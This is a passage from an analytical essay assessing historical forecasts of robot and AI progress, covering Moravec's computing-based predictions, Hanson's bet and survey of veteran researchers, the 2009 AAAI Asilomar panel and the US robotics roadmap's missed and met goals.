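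Moravec had also counted on sales to drive progress, which more computing power could not guarantee. He expected sales of robot vacuum cleaners to fund smarter robots with arms, and sales of those to fund larger ones with better hands. Robot vacuum cleaners sold well, but they mostly did not develop into these more capable machines.

Machines also gained abilities in a different order than Moravec predicted. Legged robots now learn from rewards, as he expected of mouse-level robots, and practise in simulation, as he expected of monkey-level ones. But no robot can reliably do all the chores he expected of lizard-level robots, which were supposed to come first. As Erdil notes, computers that converse fluently arrived before autonomous robots, although Moravec had expected reasoning to come last.

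Moravec gave a better account of the order in which machines would gain human abilities in a 1998 paper. He compared those abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared growing computer power to a flood that would cover the peaks last. The 2008 ladder contradicts this because it assumes that a robot with an animal's computing power will also have the animal's skill at moving and handling things. Moravec's own paradox implies that those skills are the hardest to program.

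### Moravec's own test

Moravec wrote in Scientific American in 2008 that if greater computing power was not enough to produce human abilities, people would someday find skills that "elude implementation in robots" even when the robots' computers matched the whole brain. Finding such skills would count against his forecast, but he saw no evidence yet that brains had some fundamental ability that computers lacked.

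Computers have now matched the brain by Moravec's measure of speed, but robots still lack many skills, such as working reliably in any kitchen or finding a key in a pocket by feel. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which Carlsmith prices at about $1 billion, can do roughly 4,000 times as many operations a second as Moravec thought a brain needed.

So far, the test results count against Moravec's forecast. But he set no deadline, and researchers have had only a few years to learn how to use a new kind of computer. The results also don't show what is wrong with the forecast. There are more ordinary explanations to consider before concluding that brains have a fundamental ability that computers lack, and some of them fit the evidence quite well.

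### Whether the brain needs more computing

Moravec may have underestimated the brain's computing power. In the same exchange as Hanson, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually flat and regular, so it may be a poor guide to the dense network of the cortex. He suggested that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small.

One of Sandberg's two calculations gives a lower figure than Moravec's, not a higher one. He noted that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by those numbers gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computing per gram than the rest of the brain.

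In his other calculation, Sandberg divided the cortex into about 100 million small columns of neurons with 100 trillion links between them, and assumed that each link carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. The result depends heavily on the signalling rate. Carlsmith puts the average for a single neuron at only 0.1 to 1 signals a second, partly because the brain could not supply the energy for much more. A column contains about 100 neurons and so sends more signals than a single neuron, but it is unclear how many of those signals a computer would need to handle separately.

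Carlsmith's is the most thorough of the later estimates. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusted most multiplies the number of connections between neurons by how often signals cross them, then allows for the computing needed to model each signal and to learn. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10%. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ is towards the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range. Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, and some recent models of retinal neurons suggest that the retina does more computing than Moravec assumed.

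If the true number is 10¹⁵, Moravec's date for human-level computers should be about three doublings later, or three to seven years. If it is 10¹⁷, the delay is ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years. That could explain why there are no human-level robots, but not why there are no lizard-level ones, because $1,000 would have bought enough computing for a lizard by about 2021 even if every animal needed 1,000 times more than Moravec thought.

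The nematode *C. elegans* is a simpler example of how people can have ample computing power and still not know what to program. It has 302 neurons. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, simulating its nervous system would take about a third of a MIPS, which researchers already had in the 1960s. Biologists have had a map of the connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations. This is not a direct test of Moravec's method, because he wanted to imitate what brains do, not copy them neuron by neuron.

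### Whether training was the missing cost

Moravec calculated the computing needed to run a robot's brain, but modern neural networks need far more computing to train than to run. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

In 1998 Moravec suggested that manufacturers would train robots on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, then copy the result into every machine. Companies now do something close to this. But the dates in his 2008 forecast depend on the price of a home computer, and a home computer that can run a trained robot may be far too slow to train one.

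Erdil estimates how much training a person gets by counting the operations the brain performs before age 30. If it performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ a second, the total over those roughly one billion seconds is 10²³ to 10²⁵. A single V100 would take about 30 years to perform 10²³ operations. A thousand of them, costing about $10 million, would take 12 days. Training therefore raises the cost of developing a robot, but a large company could afford it.

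Developers have gone well past that amount, though mostly for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at least 50 times Erdil's upper figure for a person. Moravec had thought it unlikely that anyone would use the most expensive machines to imitate people, who were cheap and plentiful.

In mid-2025, the largest training runs for robots that handle objects typically used about 1% as much computing as the leading models in other fields. Google DeepMind's RT-2 used 5.7 × 10²³ operations, which is within Erdil's range for a person, but it was much less dexterous. Much of its training was on text and pictures, so it had far less practice handling objects than a person gets in 30 years.

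The companies that train the largest language models also build many of the best robot models, so they could presumably have used more computing if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI infers that something else limits robot models, and suggests a shortage of robot data and the limitations of the robots themselves. This evidence is indirect, but it counts against the idea that the cost of training is the main obstacle to better robots.

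### What the staff at Willow Garage thought

J. Storrs Hall, a futurist writing for the Foresight Institute, asked staff at Willow Garage, the PR2's maker, what their bottleneck was, and they were clear that it was software. One of them told him that they never sat down to debate whether to hire another person or put a bigger computer on the robot. They evidently valued extra staff more than extra processing power.

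But they also described a vision program that measured distances. It took 13 seconds per image on a standard processor and handled 60 images a second on a graphics chip. That is 780 times faster, or 9.6 doublings, which would take more than 14 years at one doubling every 18 months. The program went from much slower than a person to slightly faster, but it detected no more detail and recognised no more objects.

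Both accounts can be true. A faster chip makes a working program quick enough to use, but someone still has to write the program. With a 780-fold speed-up, the image comparisons in the towel-folding PR2's five-minute search for a corner would have taken less than half a second, but the robot would still have needed a new program to fold a shirt.

Hall still thought that faster computers would change what programmers could attempt. His example was one of Moravec's inventions, a method of mapping a room by dividing it into a grid and adding up the evidence that each cell is empty or occupied. This method needed much more computing than earlier navigation programs, which were easily confused, but it was much harder to fool. Hall expected similar changes in almost everything a robot does.

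Moravec was largely right that cheaper computing would help solve the software problem in fields with plenty of data, such as vision, speech and text. Graphics chips, for example, made deep learning practical for recognising images. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. But there is much less data for chores, and companies cannot make up the shortage just by buying more chips.

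Moravec accepted that research takes people as well as machines. In his debate with Hanson, he imagined 1,000 researchers who would have powerful enough computers in year 20. Firing all but ten and spending the savings on supercomputers would give the remaining ten enough power by year 14, but he doubted that they could do the necessary trial and error in time. Hanson replied that if the number of researchers made no difference to how efficiently they worked, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Neither had an estimate of how much trial and error was needed, so a forecaster who could predict when the computers would be ready still couldn't predict when the robots would be.

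The 2010 forecast failed for that reason, and the 2040 forecast has the same weakness. The 2040 forecast may still be about right, since computers as fast as Moravec specified arrived well over a decade before his deadline. Epoch AI points out that if robot data became plentiful, developers could quickly apply computing power they already have, so progress might then be faster than the recent record suggests.

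## A 1991 bet on house-cleaning robots and Robin Hanson's poll of veterans

Like Moravec, J. Storrs Hall predicted that a robot would be able to clean a house by 2010. Hall, who later asked the staff at Willow Garage about their bottleneck, made his prediction in 1991 and offered to bet on it with Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist. Hanson declined and came to regret it. He later recommended a way of judging progress that doesn't rely on demonstrations or computer speeds.

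### The offer Hanson declined

*I Was Wrong* reprints a message that Hall sent to a nanotechnology email list on 7 January 1991. In it, Hall stakes $100 against Hanson's $50 that by 1 January 2010 a robot would be able to do the work of his cleaning service: vacuuming, dusting and scrubbing the bathroom fixtures. The robot was not allowed to run on a copy of anyone's brain. Hall would also lose if somebody had copied a living brain into a computer by then, so he was betting that ordinary robotics would produce such a robot before anyone copied a brain.

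Hanson replied that he put the chance somewhere between 1/5 and 4/5, so the two of them didn't disagree. Let *p* be the chance that Hall was right. Hanson would win $100 with probability 1 − *p* and lose $50 with probability *p*, so on average he would gain

100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p* dollars.

This is positive if *p* is below 2/3. Hanson's range included values on both sides of 2/3. He would gain $70 on average if the chance was 1/5, and lose $20 if it was 4/5. But the value of a single bet depends only on the average chance. If Hanson thought every value in his range equally likely, his average was 1/2 and the bet was worth $25 to him, so by his own numbers he should have accepted it. The best excuse for declining is that Hall's offer was evidence of a higher chance, since people usually offer such odds only if they think the chance is above 2/3.

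Hanson would have won, because no robot could do all three jobs in 2010. One result can't show that his range was wrong, since an event with an even chance fails to happen half the time. But Hanson says he could have known better. He had only seven years' experience in AI at the time, and he preferred talking to other young researchers to asking senior ones how fast the field was moving.

### Asking people with twenty years in a field

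In 2012 Hanson went back to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on two decades earlier, and began asking senior researchers about progress in their subfields. As he describes in *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, and whether progress had sped up. His own answer for the areas he knew best was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

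Hanson wanted answers about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight one can always define some area in which progress was great, just as a robot's builders can always find a good take among their recordings.

Hanson kept adding answers until 2017. The forecasting research group AI Impacts collects them in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page it later updated. The last column below shows how long the remaining distance would take at the same rate.

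| Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few conference attendees, 2012 | Mostly probability | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
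| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | Not given | None |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
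| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Kautz also agreed with Faltings that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling) had been at human level twenty years before. Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, gave an answer that doesn't fit into the table. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. For many purposes, becoming usable matters more than reaching human level, and it can happen long before.

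### From 5% to four centuries

If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, the rest takes

20 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years.

At 10%, it would take another 180 years, and at 5%, another 380. In 2012 Hanson concluded only that there was probably at least a century to go, and "maybe a great many centuries". He later estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable machine would take longer because it would need most of them to reach that level.

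The forecast depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. A researcher who says 5% instead of 10% adds two centuries to the forecast, yet it's hard to imagine what evidence could show which figure is right. Such errors change Hanson's forecasts much more than Moravec's, because Hanson's method assumes that progress adds up steadily rather than compounding.

Suppose instead that the distance covered doubles every ten years. A field at 5% in 2012 would reach 10% in 2022, 40% in 2042 and 100% in about 2055. The same answer therefore implies 380 more years at a constant rate but 43 with doubling. Hanson asked about acceleration to address this problem, and in 2012 nobody he asked had noticed any. But from 2014 on, four of the six people whose view he recorded said progress was speeding up, and three of them dated the change to the last few years. Averaging progress over the whole twenty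 years would have hidden this reported acceleration, which was the most useful part of their answers.

Computing power is also a problem for extrapolating from the poll. The amount available to AI researchers had grown roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before it. If covering 5% of the distance takes a thousandfold increase, the other 95% takes nineteen more such increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷. Evolution produced human brains with vastly less computation than that. Hanson has himself suggested that better hardware is behind much of the improvement in algorithms, which weakens the objection that computing power wasn't what limited progress. It seems more likely that the respondents' percentages weren't equal steps, and that later ones would take smaller increases in computing power.

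### Whether he asked the right people

The sample was small and informal. Hanson mostly asked people he met at conferences and workshops, and reported their answers himself. Open Philanthropy described the respondents as the people he "happened to ask about AI progress" and considered this a weakness of the survey.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated the answers Hanson collected and found a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which is what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies. The same method gave a median of 36 years for a larger sample of 107 machine-learning researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016. Of these researchers, 67% thought progress was accelerating.

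Hanson replied that he had only asked people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested limiting the larger sample in the same way. This moved the result towards his. The answers of the eight people with that much experience implied a wait of 142 years, compared with 24 years for the 69 people with less than ten years' experience.

Progress may have sped up, so that veterans were averaging in slow years that newcomers never saw, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Measured from 2016, the waits are 146 years for veterans and 28 for newcomers, so the newcomers' rate of progress was about five times the veterans'. If the typical newcomer had been in the field for four years and the typical veteran for twenty, acceleration could produce a ratio of five only if nothing had happened in the veterans' first sixteen years. Some of the difference must come from how people judge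 their fields, which fields they were in, or chance, since there were only eight veterans.

### Language, vision and robotics since the poll

Cardie's answer was the most optimistic for any field still short of human level, and it implied that language would get there in about 2093. Kautz's implied 2196. At Cardie's rate, the field should have covered another 13% of the distance by 2026. In that time, programs went from struggling with questions about a paragraph to conversing fluently, translating and writing working computer code. They still make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't, so whether they are at human level is debatable, but it is much harder to argue that they have covered only 13% of the distance.

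Vision has a firmer baseline, because Hanson reported the scores of the demonstration that most impressed him at the 2012 conference, a system that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges checked 2,247 pairs of videos and sentences. They thought the sentence was true in 26.7% of them, and that it described an important event in 7.9%. Hanson called this steady progress on a hard problem, with a long way to go. Current models can describe much more complicated videos and are usually right. (Meese's answer of 5% shouldn't count as a miss, because he studies vision in people and may have meant how well scientists understand it.)

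Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning also looks too low given what followed. By about 2023, a general language model not designed for the task could solve most of a small sample of the letter puzzles her field had used to study analogy. Solving standard puzzles is weaker evidence than reasoning well about unfamiliar things, but it is still much more progress than the 3% or so that her rate implied.

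The poll was most accurate about robots. Dollar's rate for grasping implies less than 0.6% of further progress by 2026, which seems too little for the change from a robot that folded towels to robots that can attempt most of Holson's challenges. But these robots still fail often, and no robot hand is close to a person's, so his judgement that nearly all the progress was still to come has proved far more accurate than the judgements about language. The veterans were also right that language was further along than grasping, whereas Moravec's ladder put reasoning last.

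They were less successful with training and explanation, which they placed at the bottom with grasping. Language models have since become useful for both. Hanson's calculation treats each subfield as advancing at its own pace, but deep learning helped many of them at once. The veterans could probably list the obstacles in their fields correctly without knowing that a method from outside would bypass several of them at once.

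### Hanson's replies

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson explained why he trusted these answers more than the usual forecasts of 40 or 50 years. He said that people thinking about something distant and abstract are too confident in simple theories and neglect messy details, while a researcher who has spent twenty years on particular problems remembers what still doesn't work. He compared the difference to that between asking people whether they will have a happy marriage and asking whether their present relationship will go well next week.

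He also pointed out that the forecasts of dates were inconsistent. Survey respondents put the date when most people would lose their jobs to machines about twice as far in the future as the date when machines could do nearly everything. If machines could do everything more cheaply, the two dates ought to be close. This is a fair reason to distrust those forecasts, but it doesn't show that the percentages are any better.

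Hanson thought experience mattered most when a demonstration was impressive. In the 1960s, people assumed that a machine able to play chess could do anything. When AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, an experienced researcher could list the simplifications that had made Go easier than most real problems. Hanson still expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

Hanson did caution that past experience is relevant if researchers are still using similar tools on similar problems, but not if the "regime" has changed. By 2019 it arguably had. Three of his own respondents had reported a recent acceleration, and the larger survey had also found one. The condition makes his method more defensible but less useful, because a forecaster has to know whether the regime is changing before deciding whether to trust the veterans.

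### Every boom looked different from inside

Hanson's own career gave him another reason for doubt. In about 1983 he read an article on AI, left a physics doctorate and moved to Silicon Valley to join the boom. *This Time Isn't Different* reprints a parable he wrote a few years later. A king pays experts to look for gold. They build sand hills in view of the castle, fill them with polished gold bars and split up into research projects. After years of little success the king cuts off the money, although there is gold in the country's real hills. The sand hills are a good description of a demonstration at its worst.

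Hanson later concluded that such booms had come every few decades for centuries. Each time, many people said that machines would soon put everyone out of work, but machines kept replacing workers at a slow and fairly steady rate. When the newspaper columnist David Brooks wrote that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data made this time different, Hanson answered that most earlier booms had all of these too. In the 2019 interview he listed booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, and said people's main evidence each time was an impressive demonstration. In *Ford’s Rise of Robots*, he made the same complaint about the writer Martin Ford's book on robots.

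He also explained how fast technical progress could produce slow change in jobs. Suppose jobs are spread evenly over 15 orders of magnitude in the ability a machine needs to replace a worker. If machines become a thousand times better in twenty years, they cover three of the 15 and replace a fifth of workers, or about 1% a year. The reasoning resembles the model of rare faults in driverless cars, where exponential effort also produced only steady gains. The 15 is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real spread. If most jobs were bunched within two or three orders of magnitude, machines would replace few workers for a long time and then many suddenly.

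Scholl and Hanson (2019) tested part of this argument in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. If a new kind of automation had arrived, the features that make a job easy to automate should have changed. They found that the 25 most informative features accounted for about 55% of the variation in how automated jobs were, looked like those of traditional automation and did not change over the period. Changes in automation also did not predict changes in pay or employment, according to the published abstract in Hanson's *No Recent Automation Revolution*. A later article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found little sign that job losses were accelerating in occupations that writers often cite as threatened.

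These results are good evidence that no revolution in jobs had begun by 2019. They can't show whether one was about to begin, and they cover only years before general language models were widely used.

The argument from booms has the same limit. If four booms were false alarms and a forecaster knows nothing else, a standard rule of thumb (add one success and one failure to the record) gives the fifth a one-in-six chance of being real. That is reason for scepticism, but far from enough to rule it out. The record so far would also look the same whether the next boom turned out to be real or another false alarm.

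Hanson went further in *This AI boom will also bust*, where he compared deep learning to a new kind of pipe that is worth installing only in the largest sizes. He thought most companies would do better with simple statistics on clean data, and expected the boom to end soon. Instead the boom grew, and deep learning proved useful for far more than a few large prediction problems. His view of driverless cars was easier to defend. Even if they replaced most drivers within a few decades, he wrote, that would be within the historical range, and another ten jobs of that size would have to be automated in the same period to be clearly outside it. Driverless taxis have not yet replaced most drivers anywhere.

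### Half the cleaning in half the homes

In his post about Hall's bet, Hanson guessed that it would take at least two decades for more than half of American households to use robots for more than half of the cleaning people did then, weighted by time saved. He wrote this after the poll began in August 2012, so the two decades end in late 2032 at the earliest.

The forecast is therefore not yet due, but it looks likely to be right. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but a household that owns one still has to dust, wipe the kitchen and scrub the bath. One reader asked why dishwashers and washing machines didn't count as robots. Under Hanson's wording their work doesn't count, because people no longer do it. Half of American households is roughly 65 million homes. To supply that many humanoids by the end of 2032, manufacturers would have to slightly more than triple production every year from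 the about 16,000 they built in 2025, and send every one to an American home. Simpler robots would be cheaper to make, but nobody yet sells one that does most of the cleaning unaided.

Hanson's guess is also much easier to get right than his estimate of centuries, because he predicts only that something won't happen soon. Under Holson's revised minimum of six years for a useful home robot, the first ones would reach the market about when Hanson's two decades end, and half of all households would take years longer to buy one. Hall's 1991 condition required only that one capable robot exist, at any price, so it could be met well before then.

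## Two expert reports of 2009, by an AI panel and by roboticists

Hanson asked researchers about progress one at a time, mostly in conversation. In 2009 two groups of experts put their views in writing. A panel of AI researchers reported that progress had been a little disappointing and that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. About 140 people from robotics laboratories, companies and government set goals for what robots should be able to do in 5, 10 and 15 years. Sebastian Thrun, whose car had won the 2005 desert race, took part in both groups.

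### The panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members. Besides Thrun, they included Andrew Ng, who worked on machine learning at Stanford, and Margaret Boden, who later told Hanson that in twenty years AI had covered 5% of the distance to human level. The members talked by email and phone for several months. Nineteen of them met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

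Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe the panel's three subgroups in an interim report from that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One, on "Pace, Concerns, Control", considered the public's long-term hopes and fears, including the idea of an intelligence explosion. Another considered shorter-term problems, such as privacy, smooth handovers between machines and people, and criminals or hostile governments using AI in malware. The third, on ethics and law, discussed who should pay when an autonomous system does unforeseen damage and how people might respond to machines that appear to have feelings.

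The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on their own research, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to modify genes, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". They wrote that AI scientists openly called that progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace, given hopes and expectations over the years". The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent machines on a large scale.

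### "Impressed and alarmed"

Markoff had given New York Times readers a different impression a few weeks earlier. He described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence". His article opened with a robot that could open doors and find electrical outlets, and the caption to its photograph read, "Servant now, master later?"

The two accounts have more in common than these phrases suggest. Markoff's examples included medical systems that simulate empathy and computer worms that had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. Horvitz and Selman also discuss machines with apparent feelings and malware that learns. Panel members worried about both, but they could worry about people misusing fairly simple programs without believing that AI was advancing quickly. The article put these worries beside the question of losing control, which the panel had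 considered and mostly dismissed, so a reader could easily conclude that rapid progress had frightened the scientists.

Markoff also wrote that the group was debating whether to limit some research. The interim report calls for more research and doesn't propose any limits, but the group may have debated limits and left the idea out of the report.

### What the panel's view of pace rested on

Neither account would have helped a forecaster much. Horvitz and Selman give no measurements of progress and no dates, and they don't say how many members shared each view. The word "disappointing" compares progress with people's hopes, so it doesn't describe a rate. A researcher who had once expected human-level machines by 1990 could be disappointed by very fast progress. The chairs also reported an acceleration in real-world applications, so they evidently thought deployment was speeding up even if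 research was not.

Their scepticism about an intelligence explosion is hard to assess for a similar reason. Some members wanted more research to define the term, and the chairs thought technical work would help clarify how likely one was. Yet the subgroup recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Its members may have had good reasons for their confidence, but the interim report doesn't give them.

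Experienced researchers' impressions have some value, but a summary of the general mood can miss a change that only a few people are working on. In June 2009, four months after the meeting, panel member Ng and two colleagues published *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009). The paper reported that graphics chips could train some neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. Within about four years, deep learning on graphics chips had transformed computer vision and made the pace of progress much less disappointing. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2009, and the panel had not set out to make a forecast.

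### The roadmap of May 2009

The roboticists were far more specific than the AI panel. Henrik Christensen, then at Georgia Tech, led their work for the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists turn research ideas into funded programmes. *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009) describes four workshops held in summer 2008, on manufacturing, service robots, medicine and emerging technologies. The organisers combined the results into a single roadmap, invited comments and presented it to members of Congress on 21 May 2009.

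Christensen's slides in *A Roadmap for US Robotics* outline the method. For each area, participants identified the economic and social reasons for wanting robots, the abilities those robots would need, and the research problems in the way. They then wrote down what they expected in 5, 10 and 15 years. They worked backwards from useful products, and no step on the slides involves measuring how fast robots had been improving.

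The organisers issued new editions in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. Christensen, Okamura and colleagues called the first two editions "a metric by which to measure progress" in *Next Generation Robotics* (2016), so it seems fair to check whether the goals were met by their dates.

*A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) sets out the manufacturing goals in full, including those for driving and robot hands. The driving and assembly goals probably come from the 2009 edition, because a 2011 blog post, *Adaptable and Reconfigurable Robotics Assembly*, gives them in nearly the same words. Counting from 2013 is therefore a more lenient test, since it gives the roboticists up to four extra years.

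### Six goals at their dates

The first five goals in this table come from the 2013 edition. The last comes from *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009), the Computing Research Association's announcement of the original roadmap.

| Goal | Due | Result at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Cars drive "in any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads", as safely as people | 2018 | Missed |
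| Cars drive in any city, on unpaved roads and to a limited extent off-road, as safely as the average human-driven car | 2023 | Missed, though cars were driving well in a few cities |
| Simple hands achieve "robust whole-hand grasp acquisition" | 2018 | Arguably met |
| Hands with ten or more independent joints achieve "limited dexterous manipulation" | 2023 | Met in laboratories |
| Workers set up a robot for a basic assembly operation on a new product in under 24 hours | 2018 | Met for simple jobs |
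| Robots could be "as prevalent as computers in daily American life" | 2019 | Missed by a wide margin |

The driving goals combine safety with the ability to drive in any city, and the two have progressed separately. Companies kept their cars to limited areas and worked on safety there, and by 2026 Waymo had good evidence that its cars injured fewer people than human drivers did. But as of late 2025 no system could drive itself in all conditions, according to the encyclopedia article *Self-driving car*. The roadmap had predicted that cars would cope with every well-marked town within five years, and its ten-year goal was for cars that could also tow broken-down vehicles.

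The hand goals are hard to score because they don't include a success rate. By 2018, simple hands could manage a whole-hand grasp, in which the fingers close around the object, with many objects, but "robust" could mean succeeding 90% of the time or 99.99%. NIST, the US standards agency, quoted the hand goals in its report on a workshop that had identified a need for performance metrics and test methods.

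For the ten-year goal, the best-known evidence is a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which a humanlike robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. It solved the cube in 60% of attempts from moderate scrambles and 20% from the hardest ones. That is certainly limited dexterous manipulation, but it is too unreliable for factory use. In the 2020 edition of *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, Christensen, Amato and colleagues (2021) still listed the lack of flexible grippers as a major limitation and hoped that research would bring robots closer to the dexterity of a young child.

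The assembly goal, by contrast, may have been too easy. By 2012 Rethink Robotics was selling Baxter, a $22,000 robot that workers could program by demonstration with little or no training. Baxter appears as an example in the 2013 edition, so for very simple jobs the goal was arguably within reach when that edition was published. Rethink Robotics closed in 2018, the year the goal was due. A short set-up time did not guarantee that customers would find enough work for the robot. According to the 2013 edition, designing and building the equipment around a robot usually cost several times as much as the robot.

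One manufacturing goal outside the table turned out well. The 2013 edition called for safety-rated software limits on where a robot arm can move to be in wide use by 2018. Christensen, Okamura and colleagues reported in 2016 that sales of robots designed to work beside people were growing by 50% a year, compared with 16% for traditional industrial robots. In the 2020 edition, Christensen, Amato and colleagues wrote that factories no longer needed physical barriers between people and robots. This fairly describes many smaller robots, but not heavy industrial arms or factory humanoids.

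The goal for everyday life was the vaguest, and the word "could" makes it almost impossible to refute. As an expectation, it was badly wrong. By 2019, about nine in ten American households had a computer and roughly one in ten had a robot vacuum cleaner. The 2020 edition reported that floor cleaners were still the main sellers in the home market and almost all companion robots could do only a limited set of tasks.

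### Goals that stayed ten years away

When Christensen introduced the 2016 edition, he said that self-driving cars had progressed faster than expected since 2013, but that dexterous grippers, easy controls and the integration of whole systems were lagging (Xconomy, *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies*, 2016). UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016) reported that self-driving cars had "far outpaced the predictions" of the 2013 edition. Christensen told his audience that children born that day would never have to learn to drive.

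He was right about grippers but spoke too soon about cars. None of the 2013 driving goals was due yet, and the first was missed two years later. The new edition's ten-year goal for driving, as Xconomy quotes it, is almost word for word the same as the 2013 one, so the deadline moved from 2023 to 2026. If the 2009 edition contained the same goal, as the 2011 blog post suggests, the original deadline was 2019, and it was postponed by seven years over seven years, even as the researchers were reporting that the field was ahead of schedule. The latest deadline is the end of October 2026, and cars still can't drive themselves in every city and on unpaved roads.

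The roboticists had described the remaining obstacles accurately in the same year, but they were much less successful at judging how long it would take to overcome them. Christensen, Okamura and colleagues acknowledged that Google's cars had driven 1.5 million miles autonomously, but noted that the cars depended on detailed maps and struggled in bad weather. They warned that many impressive robots worked only under tightly constrained conditions and were at best "demos". Christensen told the UC San Diego audience that matching human drivers' rate of fatal accidents would be "far from trivial".

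Other expectations moved in the same way:

| Expectation | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Robots as common as computers | Possible within a decade (2009) | Likely within a decade (2024) |
| A "major wave of companion robots" | About to enter the market (2016) | About to enter the market (2020) |
| Humanlike hands | Limited dexterity in ten years (2013) | Enough dexterity for basic humanlike tasks in ten years (mid-2020s) |

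The 2024 version in the first row is from *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024). The later hand goal, reported by TechSpot, comes from a separate, federally funded consortium partly led by Kevin Lynch of Northwestern University. It may be more demanding than the 2013 goal. The repeated sentence about companion robots probably reflects editing more than forecasting, because people updating a long document often keep whatever still sounds plausible. But "about to" sounds plausible in any year, so readers can't tell from it whether the wave is any closer.

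If successive editions of the roadmap keep placing a goal ten years away, a forecaster has reason to put little trust in the next edition's ten-year estimate. But machines can improve a lot even while a goal is delayed. Self-driving cars improved enormously between 2009 and 2026 and still didn't meet the roadmap's goal, because driving everywhere requires much more than driving in a few cities.

### Why a roadmap is not a forecast

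The roboticists wrote the roadmap to win funding. Three months before its release, *Update on CCC Robotics* (McCallum, 2009) reported that the organisers were already taking selected parts of it to research agencies and the White House science office. The announcement in May urged Congress to increase spending in the next budget. Four people gave presentations to members of Congress that day: Christensen; Rodney Brooks, whose company Heartland Robotics later became Rethink Robotics; and speakers from a maker of surgical robots and a company that inspects sewers with robots. All four were experts, and they also had an obvious stake in the roadmap's conclusions.

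They could still have been sincere, because a roadmap has a different purpose from a forecast. Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of learning some skill within ten years if the government pays for the research, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the government is as likely to pay as not, a forecaster should put the chance at 35%. But an official deciding whether to pay wants to know that funding raises the chance by 50 percentage points. The roadmap names the skill and a date but gives neither number. The 2013 edition states that its vision for manufacturing is achievable in 15 years "with appropriate investments in the critical technology areas".

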